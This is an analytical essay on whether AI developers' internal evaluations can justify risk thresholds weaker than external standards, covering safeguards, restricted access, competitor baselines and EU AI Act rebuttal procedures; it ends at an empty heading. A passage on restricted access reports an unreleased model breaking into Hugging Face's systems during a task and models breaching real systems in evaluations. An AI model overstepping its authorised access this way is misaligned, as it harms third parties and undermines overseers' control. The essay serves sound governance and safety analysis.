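# Whether AI developers' own evaluations can justify weaker risk thresholds than external standards

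## Risk thresholds, who sets them, and what counts as a weaker one

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, use risk thresholds that are set in advance. A model that reaches a threshold is considered too dangerous to develop or release without stronger safeguards. Governments, university researchers and standards bodies also recommend thresholds and sometimes impose them. An external threshold comes from someone other than the developer.

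A developer's limit can differ from an external one. Suppose a research group recommends that no company release a model that gives substantially more help with a biological weapon than a search engine and textbooks. A developer tests its new model and finds that it exceeds this limit. It also finds that its filters stop most dangerous requests and that a competitor already sells something similar, so it concludes that a looser limit is safe enough and releases the model. This is a deviation, meaning that the developer has used a weaker threshold than the external one, or weaker safeguards at the same threshold. Whether the developer's own analysis can justify this depends partly on what kind of limit is in dispute and how much authority it has.

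### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold is a limit on the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The United States had one from October 2023 until January 2025, when the government rescinded the executive order that contained it. Companies planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the government and report the results of their safety tests. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower figure, 10^25.

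A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. The paper comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of a harm. In the best-known example, from US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sketches a possible equivalent for AI, in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage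 points.

Most developers' policies set thresholds for capability, even though the underlying concern is risk, because capability is easier to measure. Frontier AI has almost no record of past disasters from which to calculate probabilities, so estimates of rare catastrophes rely heavily on expert judgement, whereas testers can check whether a model troubleshoots a laboratory protocol correctly. Capability also has a causal link to harm, since the knowledge that helps a chemist design a drug may help somebody else design a toxin. But it is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on how many people want to do harm, how competent they are, whether they can get at the model, and how well society has prepared. Compute is a proxy for capability and so an even less direct measure of risk, which is why Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve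 a closer look.

They also describe how the measures should connect. A regulator or company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, which traces the paths from a capability to a harm, and uses it to find the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold. A developer who disputes an external capability threshold therefore often accepts that the AI model has the capability but denies that it would lead to as much harm as the risk model estimates.

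### Who sets thresholds, and which ones bind

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set out the thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The companies would choose the thresholds themselves, although they promised to do so "with input from trusted actors" (quoted in Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025, *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*). At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU said they intended to define their own thresholds before the next summit, in France. The companies have done more so far. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that helped originate such policies, lists twelve developers that have published one.

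*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, makes the most specific outside recommendations. It proposes limits in eight categories of risk, three of which overlap with what developers themselves track.

| Risk | A model reaches the Berkeley threshold if it... |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | is substantially more useful than baseline sources (internet archives, scientific literature, technical manuals) for information, planning and execution in malicious use |
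| Cyber operations | has the expertise to help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks; or changes attackers' methods faster than defences develop; or makes attacks on previously unaffected targets more efficient or effective |
| Model autonomy | carries out open-ended machine-learning work that contributes to critical steps in improving models; or can copy itself or smuggle itself out; or could serve to develop offensive lethal autonomous weapons; or substantially accelerates research in AI, robotics or other sensitive fields |

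Much depends on the word "substantially", which Raman and colleagues define only as more than detectable. Their example of an effect that is detectable but not significant is a 10% gain on a single measure such as accuracy. They set the limit at "substantial" to leave a margin of safety before "severe". They also acknowledge that the CBRN threshold leaves out a novice's chance of obtaining the materials for a weapon. A novice's access to weapons knowledge might be tolerable if that chance were almost zero, but they lacked reliable estimates of it and chose the cautious limit. A developer who claims to have a reliable estimate is therefore addressing a question that the recommendation leaves open.

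In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, published a framework in July 2025 with two levels of limit. Red lines mark unacceptable outcomes, such as "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents" (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). Yellow lines are early warnings. The idea goes back to *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which proposed basic testing for models below the yellow line and more rigorous assurance above it. Under the framework, a model in the green zone can go into routine use with continuous monitoring, one in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and one in the red zone requires the developer to suspend development or release. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that the laboratory tried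 the scheme on 18 language models and found none over a red line, but could not rule out that most of them were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

The Berkeley and Shanghai limits are not binding. Raman and colleagues offer the Berkeley limits as a starting point for others' deliberations, and the Shanghai framework is meant as an example for developers to adopt. The Seoul commitments are also voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) presents its consensus threshold for biological risk mainly as a prompt for further assessment or safeguards. Of the AI thresholds described here, only the compute thresholds have had legal force, and crossing one brings duties to test and report but does not make the model illegal. Even the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets the companies that sign it decide what level of risk is acceptable,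 though they must set measurable thresholds and justify them, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). More than 300 prominent figures have urged governments to conclude a binding agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, in an appeal cited in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). For now, external capability thresholds are usually advice, and the bodies that issue them have no power to reject a developer's reasons for departing from them.

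### Four ways for a threshold to be weaker

The clearest way for a developer to deviate from an external standard is to set a higher limit. The Berkeley threshold for CBRN weapons depends on whether a model is substantially more useful than existing sources, but a developer might act only when its model matches a human expert. Raman and colleagues object to limits at expert level, especially for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. They suggest a threshold perhaps halfway to expert performance.

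A developer can also weaken a threshold by keeping the same limit but acting later. Raman and colleagues accept that self-replication could be the red line for autonomy, but they want the threshold set several levels before it. A company that waits until a model can replicate has the same red line but no safety margin. The choice of statistic can also weaken a threshold. Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with a stated baseline. Suppose the limit is an uplift of 10 percentage points, and a trial gives an average of 7, with a confidence interval from 1 to 13. A developer may proceed if it compares the average with the limit, but must stop if it compares the upper end of the interval. Raman and colleagues say that an interval overlapping the threshold should lead to a larger trial.

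Lighter safeguards at the same limit are harder to spot, because the two thresholds match on paper. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes a two-step process in most developers' policies. When a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer examines it more closely, then judges whether it is acceptable to deploy with its safeguards in place. The published criteria for that second judgement use words like "sufficiently" and "appropriately", so two companies can agree on what a model can do and still protect it very differently. Raman and colleagues would give safeguards no credit under some thresholds, arguing that, as of early 2025, users could get round or remove virtually all of them.

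The last form is a more permissive baseline. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what existing tools or competitors' models already create, so it depends on which tools and models are counted. If the limit is 3 percentage points of added risk and five successive models each add 2 points to the one before, no release crosses the limit when measured against its predecessor, but the fifth brings the total to 10 points above the level before the first. The Forum calls this "risk creep" and Raman and colleagues call it a slippery slope, but the Forum also warns that a fixed baseline could handicap a careful developer while others proceed with fewer safeguards. As of June 2025, its members had not settled the matter. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, while Meta asked whether a model made possible anything that existing tools, including other frontier models,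 did not. Koessler and colleagues worry that if companies count models that competitors are expected to release, each might behave recklessly in part because it expects the others to.

However, a threshold with a larger number is not always weaker. American rules for rocket launches used to set three separate limits, each of 30 in a million, for debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The new figure is more than three times each old one, but the total permitted risk is about the same, because the old limits added up to 90 in a million. Comparing a developer's threshold with an external one therefore requires first checking that both cover the same harms over the same period.

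### Who should decide

Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds. In the meantime, they advise companies to set risk thresholds, use them to help derive capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They argue for fixing any limit beforehand because companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight. They concede that a company that cannot change the limit gains by producing a low risk estimate instead, and that regulators may end up having to make their own estimates.

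Raman and colleagues go further and say that industry cannot set tolerances alone, because appetite for risk differs between institutions and countries. Damage to infrastructure that a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic in a poor one. They cite a 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds. Newman and colleagues want independent bodies to help choose the thresholds as well as test models against them. They do not count industry associations as independent, because the leading developers provide nearly all of their funding.

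Even the industry's Frontier Model Forum grants that the final decision on how to trade risks against benefits needs public debate and input from many groups. It defends developers' present practice in the absence of common standards. How dangerous a particular model is in a particular setting is a question of fact, and the developer holds much of the evidence. But its evaluations can't determine how much danger other people should have to bear, because that is a question of values.

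A developer's case is strongest on the factual question, and nuclear power offers a precedent for it. American safety goals for nuclear plants consider the risk of death to individuals within one mile of the plant and the risk to the population within 50 miles. The same reactor therefore poses a different risk in a desert than beside a city, so an operator can make a site-specific analysis, which assesses one plant in its own location. The equivalent for AI is a system-specific analysis, which assesses one model together with its own safeguards, users and deployment. But this analysis cannot be limited to a local population, since people anywhere in the world can use a model or suffer from its use. The developer knows its model and sees how customers use it, but it lacks the intelligence governments hold on who might want to misuse it.

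Such an analysis can also lead to stricter thresholds. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that the same capability can fall below a threshold in one release and above it in another. Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote the framework jointly. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for abuse and close accounts. Once it publishes the weights, it can do neither, and a skilled team can remove the safeguards and pass the altered copy to people who could not have made it themselves. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of it, and that its thresholds may need to be lower than those for a closed model.

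## The arguments a developer can make for a weaker threshold

A developer that wants a weaker threshold than an outside body recommends has to explain why the recommended threshold overstates its model's danger. It can claim that the threshold measures the wrong thing, that its safeguards prevent the harm, that few people will have access to the model, or that competitors have already released something just as dangerous. Companies often combine these claims, but each needs its own evidence.

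### The limit measures the wrong thing

Training compute and test scores are only proxies for danger. A developer can argue that its model exceeds a limit on one of them but lacks the dangerous ability. If the developer is right, applying the limit delays a useful product without protecting anyone.

The argument works best against compute thresholds. A company could use 10^26 operations to train a video-generation model that would be no help to a bioterrorist. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026) includes a compute threshold at that level, but Meta uses it only to decide which models to examine. Meta also examines smaller models that it expects to be unusually capable in a dangerous field. Test results then determine what the company may do with the model.

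For cyberattacks, Meta starts with simple challenges in which the model has ten tries to break into one weakly defended machine or solve a self-contained puzzle. If the model's success rate is below 75% in every category, Meta rates the cyber risk as moderate or lower and stops testing. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the model as high-risk and delays deployment until the model has tried harder tasks, such as getting through a defended corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alarm. Meta can still deploy a model that passes the easy tests but fails the hard ones. This is the most respectable form of the argument from a faulty proxy, because the developer assumes the danger is real until better tests give it a reason not to.

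A developer can also concede that its model has a dangerous capability but dispute that this would lead to harm. Meta and OpenAI both reason this way about nuclear weapons. Meta has set no nuclear threshold so far, on the grounds that access to materials is a bigger obstacle to building a bomb than lack of expertise. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, includes the same point about fissile material and specialised equipment, and adds that the necessary expertise is classified. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, since Raman and colleagues found no reliable estimate of how often a novice would fail to get the materials.

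The main objection is that the developer has to prove that a model cannot do something. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers failed to bring it out. OpenAI accepts this in its framework, treating the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI also says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out.

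A proxy such as training compute may be too strict for one model and too lenient for another. Raman and colleagues point out that intolerable risks can arise without a large training run, and that cheaper computing makes it easier to add dangerous skills to an existing open-weight model. So a company that calls compute a poor guide to danger is also giving a reason to test models below the compute threshold, though it has little incentive to say so.

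A measure that OpenAI proposed in late November 2026 would raise the same problem. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the industry base shared thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains a model makes by reasoning in steps. A model could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while becoming much more capable. The values that OpenAI has published also come from its internal code, which outsiders cannot check, so in a dispute over whether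 a model had crossed the limit, only the developer could calculate the relevant figure.

### The safeguards stop the harm

Capability thresholds usually apply to a model before the developer adds protections. Customers use a model trained to refuse dangerous requests. Filters screen its inputs and outputs, and the company can close customers' accounts. A developer can argue that the risk to the public comes from this whole system, and that a threshold for the unprotected model ignores most of what the company has done to make it safe.

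Developers' own policies already work like this. OpenAI deploys a model if the risk that remains after safeguards is at a level it considers acceptable. In September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks under its own policy. It responded by strengthening the safeguards for the release. Meta has moved in the same direction. Under its 2025 policy, the instruction was "stop" for a model at the highest threshold and "do not release" for one at the next level. The 2026 version replaced these with "develop with mitigations" and "deploy with mitigations", so no threshold now rules out going ahead if Meta can show that its safeguards are good enough.

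An invented example shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose 20 people a year try to use a model to build a weapon, and the model raises each one's chance of success by one percentage point. Without safeguards, the model would cause 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 extra successes a year, or one every five years. Suppose the external limit is 0.02 a year, or one every fifty years.

| Share of attempts the safeguards stop | Attempts that get through | Extra successes a year | Compared with the limit of 0.02 |
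|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.2 | Ten times the limit |
| 70% | 6 | 0.06 | Three times the limit |
| 90% | 2 | 0.02 | At the limit |
| 95% | 1 | 0.01 | Half the limit |

A developer has a good case for releasing a model that would be far over the limit without safeguards if those safeguards stop 95% of attempts, but no case if they stop only 70%. Only the developer has measured the block rate, so an outsider who sees the company's conclusion without the data cannot tell which row of the table applies.

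The estimate also depends on the number of attempts and on what the developer counts as an attempt. With 40 attempts a year, a block rate of 95% only just meets the limit. Suppose instead that there are 20 attackers a year and the filters stop 95% of individual requests, but each attacker submits ten rewordings of the question. If each request has an independent chance of getting through, about 40% of attackers receive an answer, and the expected number of extra successes is 0.08 a year, four times the limit. A developer that took 95% to be the share of attackers stopped could, in good faith, underestimate the risk by a factor of eight. The filters would have to stop about 99% of requests to meet the 0.02 limit.

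Meta has published an example of the block rates it would accept on BioTIER, which tests whether a model refuses to give information that could support the development of biological weapons. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time against a typical range of attacks designed to defeat its refusals. Applied to the invented example, those rates would leave 0.04 and 0.12 extra successes a year, both over the limit. The comparison is loose because a score on test questions differs from the share of real plots that a company would stop. Meta also calls the figures illustrative and says it may demand more of a riskier model. Even so, a developer could meet a criterion like this and still be well above an external limit.

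Meta gives a number, but OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has been criticized for being less specific. After OpenAI revised it in April 2025, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained that the sections on safeguards did not specify a level of assurance, which left the policy without much of a commitment. Part of the reason may be that companies find it hard to measure how well their safeguards work. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), said that companies appeared to lack rigorous methods for this. The UK's AI Security Institute had proposed some, but it was unclear whether companies commonly used them.

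Raman and colleagues would avoid the problem by leaving safeguards out of some thresholds. They distrust safeguards because users can write jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering a request it should refuse, and because anyone who can train the model further can undo its refusals. The studies they cite date from 2022 to 2024, and they limit the claim to "at least at this point in time". They also want thresholds that can change if developers produce robust safeguards.

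It is still unclear whether safeguards have improved enough since then to deserve credit. Meta's 40% criterion, published more than a year later, suggests that the company still expected many attacks to succeed. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would begin evaluating its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. If they publish block rates, outsiders could use them in a calculation like the one above. The announcement is evidence of access, but not of how well the safeguards work.

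For open-weight models, Raman and colleagues' objection hardly depends on the state of the technology, since a skilled user can remove the protections. Meta accounts for this by testing such models against adversaries who can retrain them, and by training the models in the dangerous field to estimate the most anyone could get out of them. In the invented example, the block rate is zero for an attacker who can remove the protections. If all 20 attackers have that skill, or get the model from someone who does, the expected harm returns to 0.2 a year, however well the safeguards performed on the developer's own servers.

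### Few people will have access

A limit meant for public release may be too strict for a model that only a company's staff or a few vetted customers can use. Restricted access reduces the number of attempts to get help from the model, whereas safeguards reduce the share that succeed. If vetting keeps out 19 of the 20 attackers in the example, the expected harm falls to 0.01 a year even without filters. The developer can also watch a small group of users more closely and cut off anyone who misuses the model.

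Meta rates a model's cyber risk separately for each planned kind of deployment: internal use, access for vetted outsiders, trials with a small percentage of users, general release in its products, and publication of the weights. The same model can be high-risk in one kind of deployment and acceptable in another.

The best case for a narrow release is in computer security, where the skills needed to find a flaw also help to repair it. For a model that reaches its cyber threshold, Meta says it will consider deployments that favour defenders, including large software companies, widely used open-source projects and security services. If they find and fix the flaws before attackers get a similar tool, the release lowers the total risk, a benefit that would be lost if the threshold blocked all deployment. There is no comparable case for giving a few trusted biologists a model that designs pathogens,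 because a vaccine takes far longer to produce and distribute than a software patch. Meta does, however, see value in giving vetted researchers fuller access for legitimate science.

But restricting the users does not prevent harm that the model causes by itself. Meta acknowledges that people could be about as likely to lose control of a model in any type of deployment, including internal use. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, it was trying to complete a task at the time. The model had no customers, so vetting customers could not have prevented the breach. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that Anthropic then said its own models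 had breached real-world systems during evaluations.

OpenAI concluded that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. It paused some work that allowed models to execute code or reach the internet, isolated its test systems more strictly, and introduced monitoring designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. That is quick enough to catch a customer who spends weeks planning an attack, but it may be too slow for a model that can finish one before anybody reads the alert. A developer that relies on monitoring therefore needs to show that it will detect worrying behaviour and can intervene in time.

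The argument that restricted access lowers risk also depends on the company's security, because a thief who copies the model's weights avoids the vetting, monitoring and filters. For that reason, Meta's highest threshold for chemical and biological risks includes harm that could occur before full deployment, through stolen weights, internal use or the model's own actions.

The argument also depends on the developer continuing to keep access narrow. A company can use narrow access to justify a looser threshold, then widen access a month later. Meta undertakes to update its published risk report when it gives a model more scope, for instance by moving from a closed release to an open one. However, Meta also presumes that a model keeps its rating after modifications that the company considers non-material, even if they increase a relevant capability. A developer could make several such changes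 without reconsidering the original decision. Any exception that depends on who can use a model, and with what tools, should lapse when either changes.

### Competitors already create the risk

A developer can also admit that its model is dangerous and poorly protected when judged by an outside body's standards, but argue that the model adds little risk because a terrorist can already get the same help from another company's model. Williams and colleagues accept that comparing a model with a baseline is often sensible, because a difference in risk is easier to measure than the total risk, but they question using a competitor's latest model as the baseline.

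By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety policies had referred, openly or by implication, to competitors' models. Several companies have since changed their policies.

| Company | What its 2025 policy said about other models | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent measures | Replaced the policy in 2026 |
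| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable ones | Was rewriting the policy in August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | It might adjust its security levels if a model was not meaningfully different from public models with weaker security | |
| Meta | A model was critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model" | Adopted a stricter main test in April 2026 |
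| Microsoft | It considered how much a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models | |
| Amazon | It looked for "material" uplift beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models | |

The clauses differ in how much they permit. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. A year later the company extended this to cases where any competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk. It promised that it would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

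OpenAI attached the most conditions when it introduced its clause in April 2025. It would first have to confirm rigorously that a competitor had released such a system. It would then have to judge that lowering its safeguards did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and remain more protective than the competitor. The full clause, which Williams and colleagues reproduce, also commits OpenAI to share information supporting its claim. OpenAI's separate May 2026 framework does not replace this policy, which OpenAI (2026) describes as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

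Google DeepMind has narrowed its position. In February 2025 it said that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September but kept the clause on security levels and a statement that its recommendations would be "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applied them.

Meta made the largest change. Under its old test, a model had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which meant being an essential controlling factor. If a competitor's model was equally capable, neither model would be essential, so Meta's would not meet the test. Meta's main test is now whether a model would "substantially contribute", which it defines as being a material factor, and two models can both be material factors in the same attack. The old wording remains in one part of the definition of critical risk. Competitors' models also still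 affect the measurements. Meta chooses which catastrophes to track by asking what people could not do without general-purpose AI, but in its uplift studies the comparison group may use existing AI models as well as textbooks and the internet. As those models improve, a given new model will show less uplift.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI explained their reasoning in any detail. Anthropic said that its own model would add little risk in these circumstances, and OpenAI said that a competitor's unsafe release would limit how much its own safeguards could reduce the danger. Williams and colleagues also suspect a commercial motive, since safeguards take time and money, but no company gives this as a reason in its policy.

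They doubt that a company could establish what the argument requires. It would have to know what the competitor's model can do, and developers struggle to determine this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections while still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that called for them. A company making the argument would also have to know that the competitor's protections are weaker, although some are confidential and others do not show in a model's behaviour. If it overrates the competitor's model or underrates the competitor's safeguards, it will see a reason to relax its own.

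Altman and Brockman wrote in November 2026 that OpenAI was increasingly making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". They meant this as an argument for common standards. But without that knowledge, OpenAI would find it hard to meet its own condition of rigorously confirming what a competitor has done.

Even a developer that knows everything about its competitor could add to the harm by lowering its own safeguards. In the invented example, suppose another company has released an unprotected model that offers attackers the same help. If all 20 attackers know about that model and can use it, the developer adds no harm by removing its safeguards, which have stopped 95% of attempts until now. But if five of the attackers do not know about the other model or cannot get it to run, removing the safeguards adds almost 0.05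 successes a year, more than twice the limit. Two models can also be more useful together than either is alone, if each is good at a different part of the task.

The argument is even weaker for harms that do not involve a determined attacker. If a model gives bad medical advice or encourages a suicidal user, each additional user is another person at risk, whatever other companies' models do. The same goes for loss of control. In an example from Williams and colleagues, one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, and adding a second such model could double the probability that one of them escapes.

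They also consider how a court might treat the claim. A company that recognised a risk, protected against it and then withdrew the protection could hardly call the harm unforeseeable. They compare the situation to that of a man who worked at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mine's owner could say that he would have fallen ill without exposure at that mine, but some courts would hold all five owners liable.

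### The ratchet

Competitor comparisons can raise the accepted level of risk even if every company measures correctly and keeps to its policy. Suppose a developer may release a model if it is no more than 10% riskier than the last one. After ten releases at the limit, the risk is 1.1^10, or about 2.6 times the original level. After 25, it is nearly eleven times the original level, even though nobody ever decided that this much risk was acceptable.

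Risk can ratchet up faster if companies may use one another's models as the baseline. Five developers that each release two models a year will release ten in one year, which might take a single developer five years. Raman and colleagues warn of exponential growth in risk for this reason. They particularly object to judging each open-weight release against the one before, because nobody can withdraw a model whose weights are public. Williams and colleagues call the gradual increase in risk a "boiling frog" effect. They also describe a faster increase, in which one company drops its protections and the others follow to avoid losing business, so that the least responsible developer sets the standard for all.

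OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the competitor is meant to prevent such a race, but on its own it would still allow safeguards to become much weaker. In the invented example, a developer whose safeguards stop 95% of attempts could weaken them to stop only 51% if a competitor's stop 50%. Its model would then account for 0.098 successful attempts a year instead of 0.01. The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase therefore has to prevent this weakening, and applying it requires the judgements about competitors and attackers that companies find hardest to make.

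A fixed baseline keeps the limit from loosening with each release, because the tenth release has to meet the same limit as the first. OpenAI uses one in its 2026 framework for chemical and biological weapons, where it asks how much a model would help a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. A developer could not pass that test by pointing to a competitor's 2026 release. However, a careful company that keeps to a fixed baseline may lose business to less careful ones.

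### When restraint achieves little

The developer's best argument for a weaker threshold applies when an equally capable model is freely available and unprotected. One company's refusals will then frustrate legitimate scientists, while an informed attacker will use the other model. Williams and colleagues agree that it seems reasonable to relax safeguards in such a case. The argument is strongest when the competitor's model is open-weight, because the developer can download it, test it and see how easily its protections can be removed. The EU's code of practice appears to allow this comparison for security measures, though it is less clear about other safeguards. When the competitor's model is closed, the developer has much less evidence for the comparison.

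Even if restraint by one company achieves little, restraint by several may achieve a good deal, and each company that abandons it makes it less useful for the rest. The limited effect of acting alone is therefore a better argument for common rules than for lower safeguards. Anthropic's promise to lobby for regulation reflected this, as does OpenAI's call for shared standards that would not penalise caution. OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 at "a real competitive cost". A developer that cites such a competitive disadvantage has explained why it wants a weaker threshold, but it still has to show that the threshold is safe.

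### Which facts belong to the developer

A developer can argue that a limit measures the wrong thing or that its safeguards stop the harm. Both claims depend largely on the developer's own system, so it can test what its model does and how often its filters fail, and it can let an outsider repeat the work. It has less control over the other inputs. In the invented example, the 20 attempts a year depend on how many people want such a weapon, which the developer can't learn by testing its model.

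A developer has direct evidence for only part of the argument from restricted access. It knows which customers it has admitted and what its monitoring records, but it can only estimate whether a customer will pass on the model's output or whether somebody will steal the weights. The claim about competitors depends least on the developer's own system. The developer can test its own model, but the comparison also depends on what competitors' models can do, how well those companies protect them, and which model an attacker would choose.

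## Where the law lets a developer argue against a threshold

Most external thresholds for AI are recommendations, which developers can depart from without permission. To depart from a legal threshold, a developer has to dispute it through whatever procedure the law provides. The European Union's AI Act has the clearest such procedure. But EU rules also leave developers considerable freedom to decide how much risk is acceptable, and American state laws leave them more.

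### Disputing the EU's presumption

The AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models present "systemic risk". These companies must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The category is meant for models with high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act uses training compute as a proxy, and *Article 51* presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities.

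A company can rebut the presumption. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's edition, lets a provider (roughly, the company that puts a model on the market) submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, but the Commission's consolidated text marks no amendments in either article.

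The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the procedure. They do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

A company allocates its computing power before a large training run, so the Commission expects it to estimate the total in advance. If the estimate is over the threshold, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks, and it may attach its arguments to the notification. Because the model may still be in training at that point, the Commission accepts forecasts, such as benchmark scores predicted from how performance improves with scale. It also strongly advises companies to include anything else that affects what the model can do, such as its architecture, training data and expected use of tools.

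The company has to supply the evidence, and Article 52 requires the Commission to reject its arguments if it fails to demonstrate that the model presents no systemic risk. A company that disputes the presumption of high-impact capabilities must present arguments "manifestly calling into question this presumption", so a few doubts about compute as a measure would probably not be enough.

The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. The Act could apply to the video-generation model in the earlier example, because the Commission may treat a text-to-video model as general-purpose. That model was trained with 10^26 operations, ten times the compute that triggers the presumption, so its developer starts in a weaker position than one whose model used 1.1 × 10^25. However, the Commission also looks at benchmark scores and other signs of capability, which might show that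 the video model is far behind the leading language models. The guidelines contain no formula for weighing the compute against the scores.

Developers of some narrow models have no presumption to rebut, because their models are not general-purpose. The Commission's examples are models that only transcribe speech, play chess or predict the weather, which don't count as general-purpose even if their training used a lot of compute.

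For other models, the argument is mainly about how they compare with the most advanced ones. The Commission does not treat "high-impact capabilities" as a fixed level, because the most advanced models keep improving. A model that ranked among them in 2025 might fall outside the category two years later despite being no less dangerous. A successful rebuttal can therefore show only that a model is behind its competitors, not that it is safe. The Commission can also designate a model as presenting systemic risk under other criteria, even after accepting a company's arguments.

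Under the guidelines, a company cannot avoid classification by pointing to safeguards, installed or planned, which is the argument developers rely on most in their own policies. In the Commission's view, a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the company must keep assessing and reducing. This is sensible, because the extra duties include checking that the safeguards work, and a company that could avoid those duties by promising safeguards would also avoid the checks. The company can still count its safeguards towards its duty to reduce the risk.

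Submitting arguments does not suspend any of these duties. Before rejecting a company's arguments, the Commission must send the company a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the Commission's file. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition for classification, so a company that put off its safety work while it waited would already be in breach. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the company. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if the information it gave turns out to be seriously incomplete or wrong. The Commission may then reverse its decision.

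Outsiders may learn little from a successful rebuttal, because Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk but not the arguments that kept a model off it. The Commission has to give reasons for its decision, but the article does not require it to publish them.

Rebuttals may need to be more common than the word "exceptionally" suggests. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) assumed that the systemic-risk rules would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years, and asked the Commission for a "rapid and reliable" way to contest the presumption. They also suggested raising the threshold or basing it on something other than compute. The Commission has the power to change the threshold, and if most models above it are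 no longer near the frontier, doing so would be more efficient than hearing the same argument from each company.

### Complying by other means

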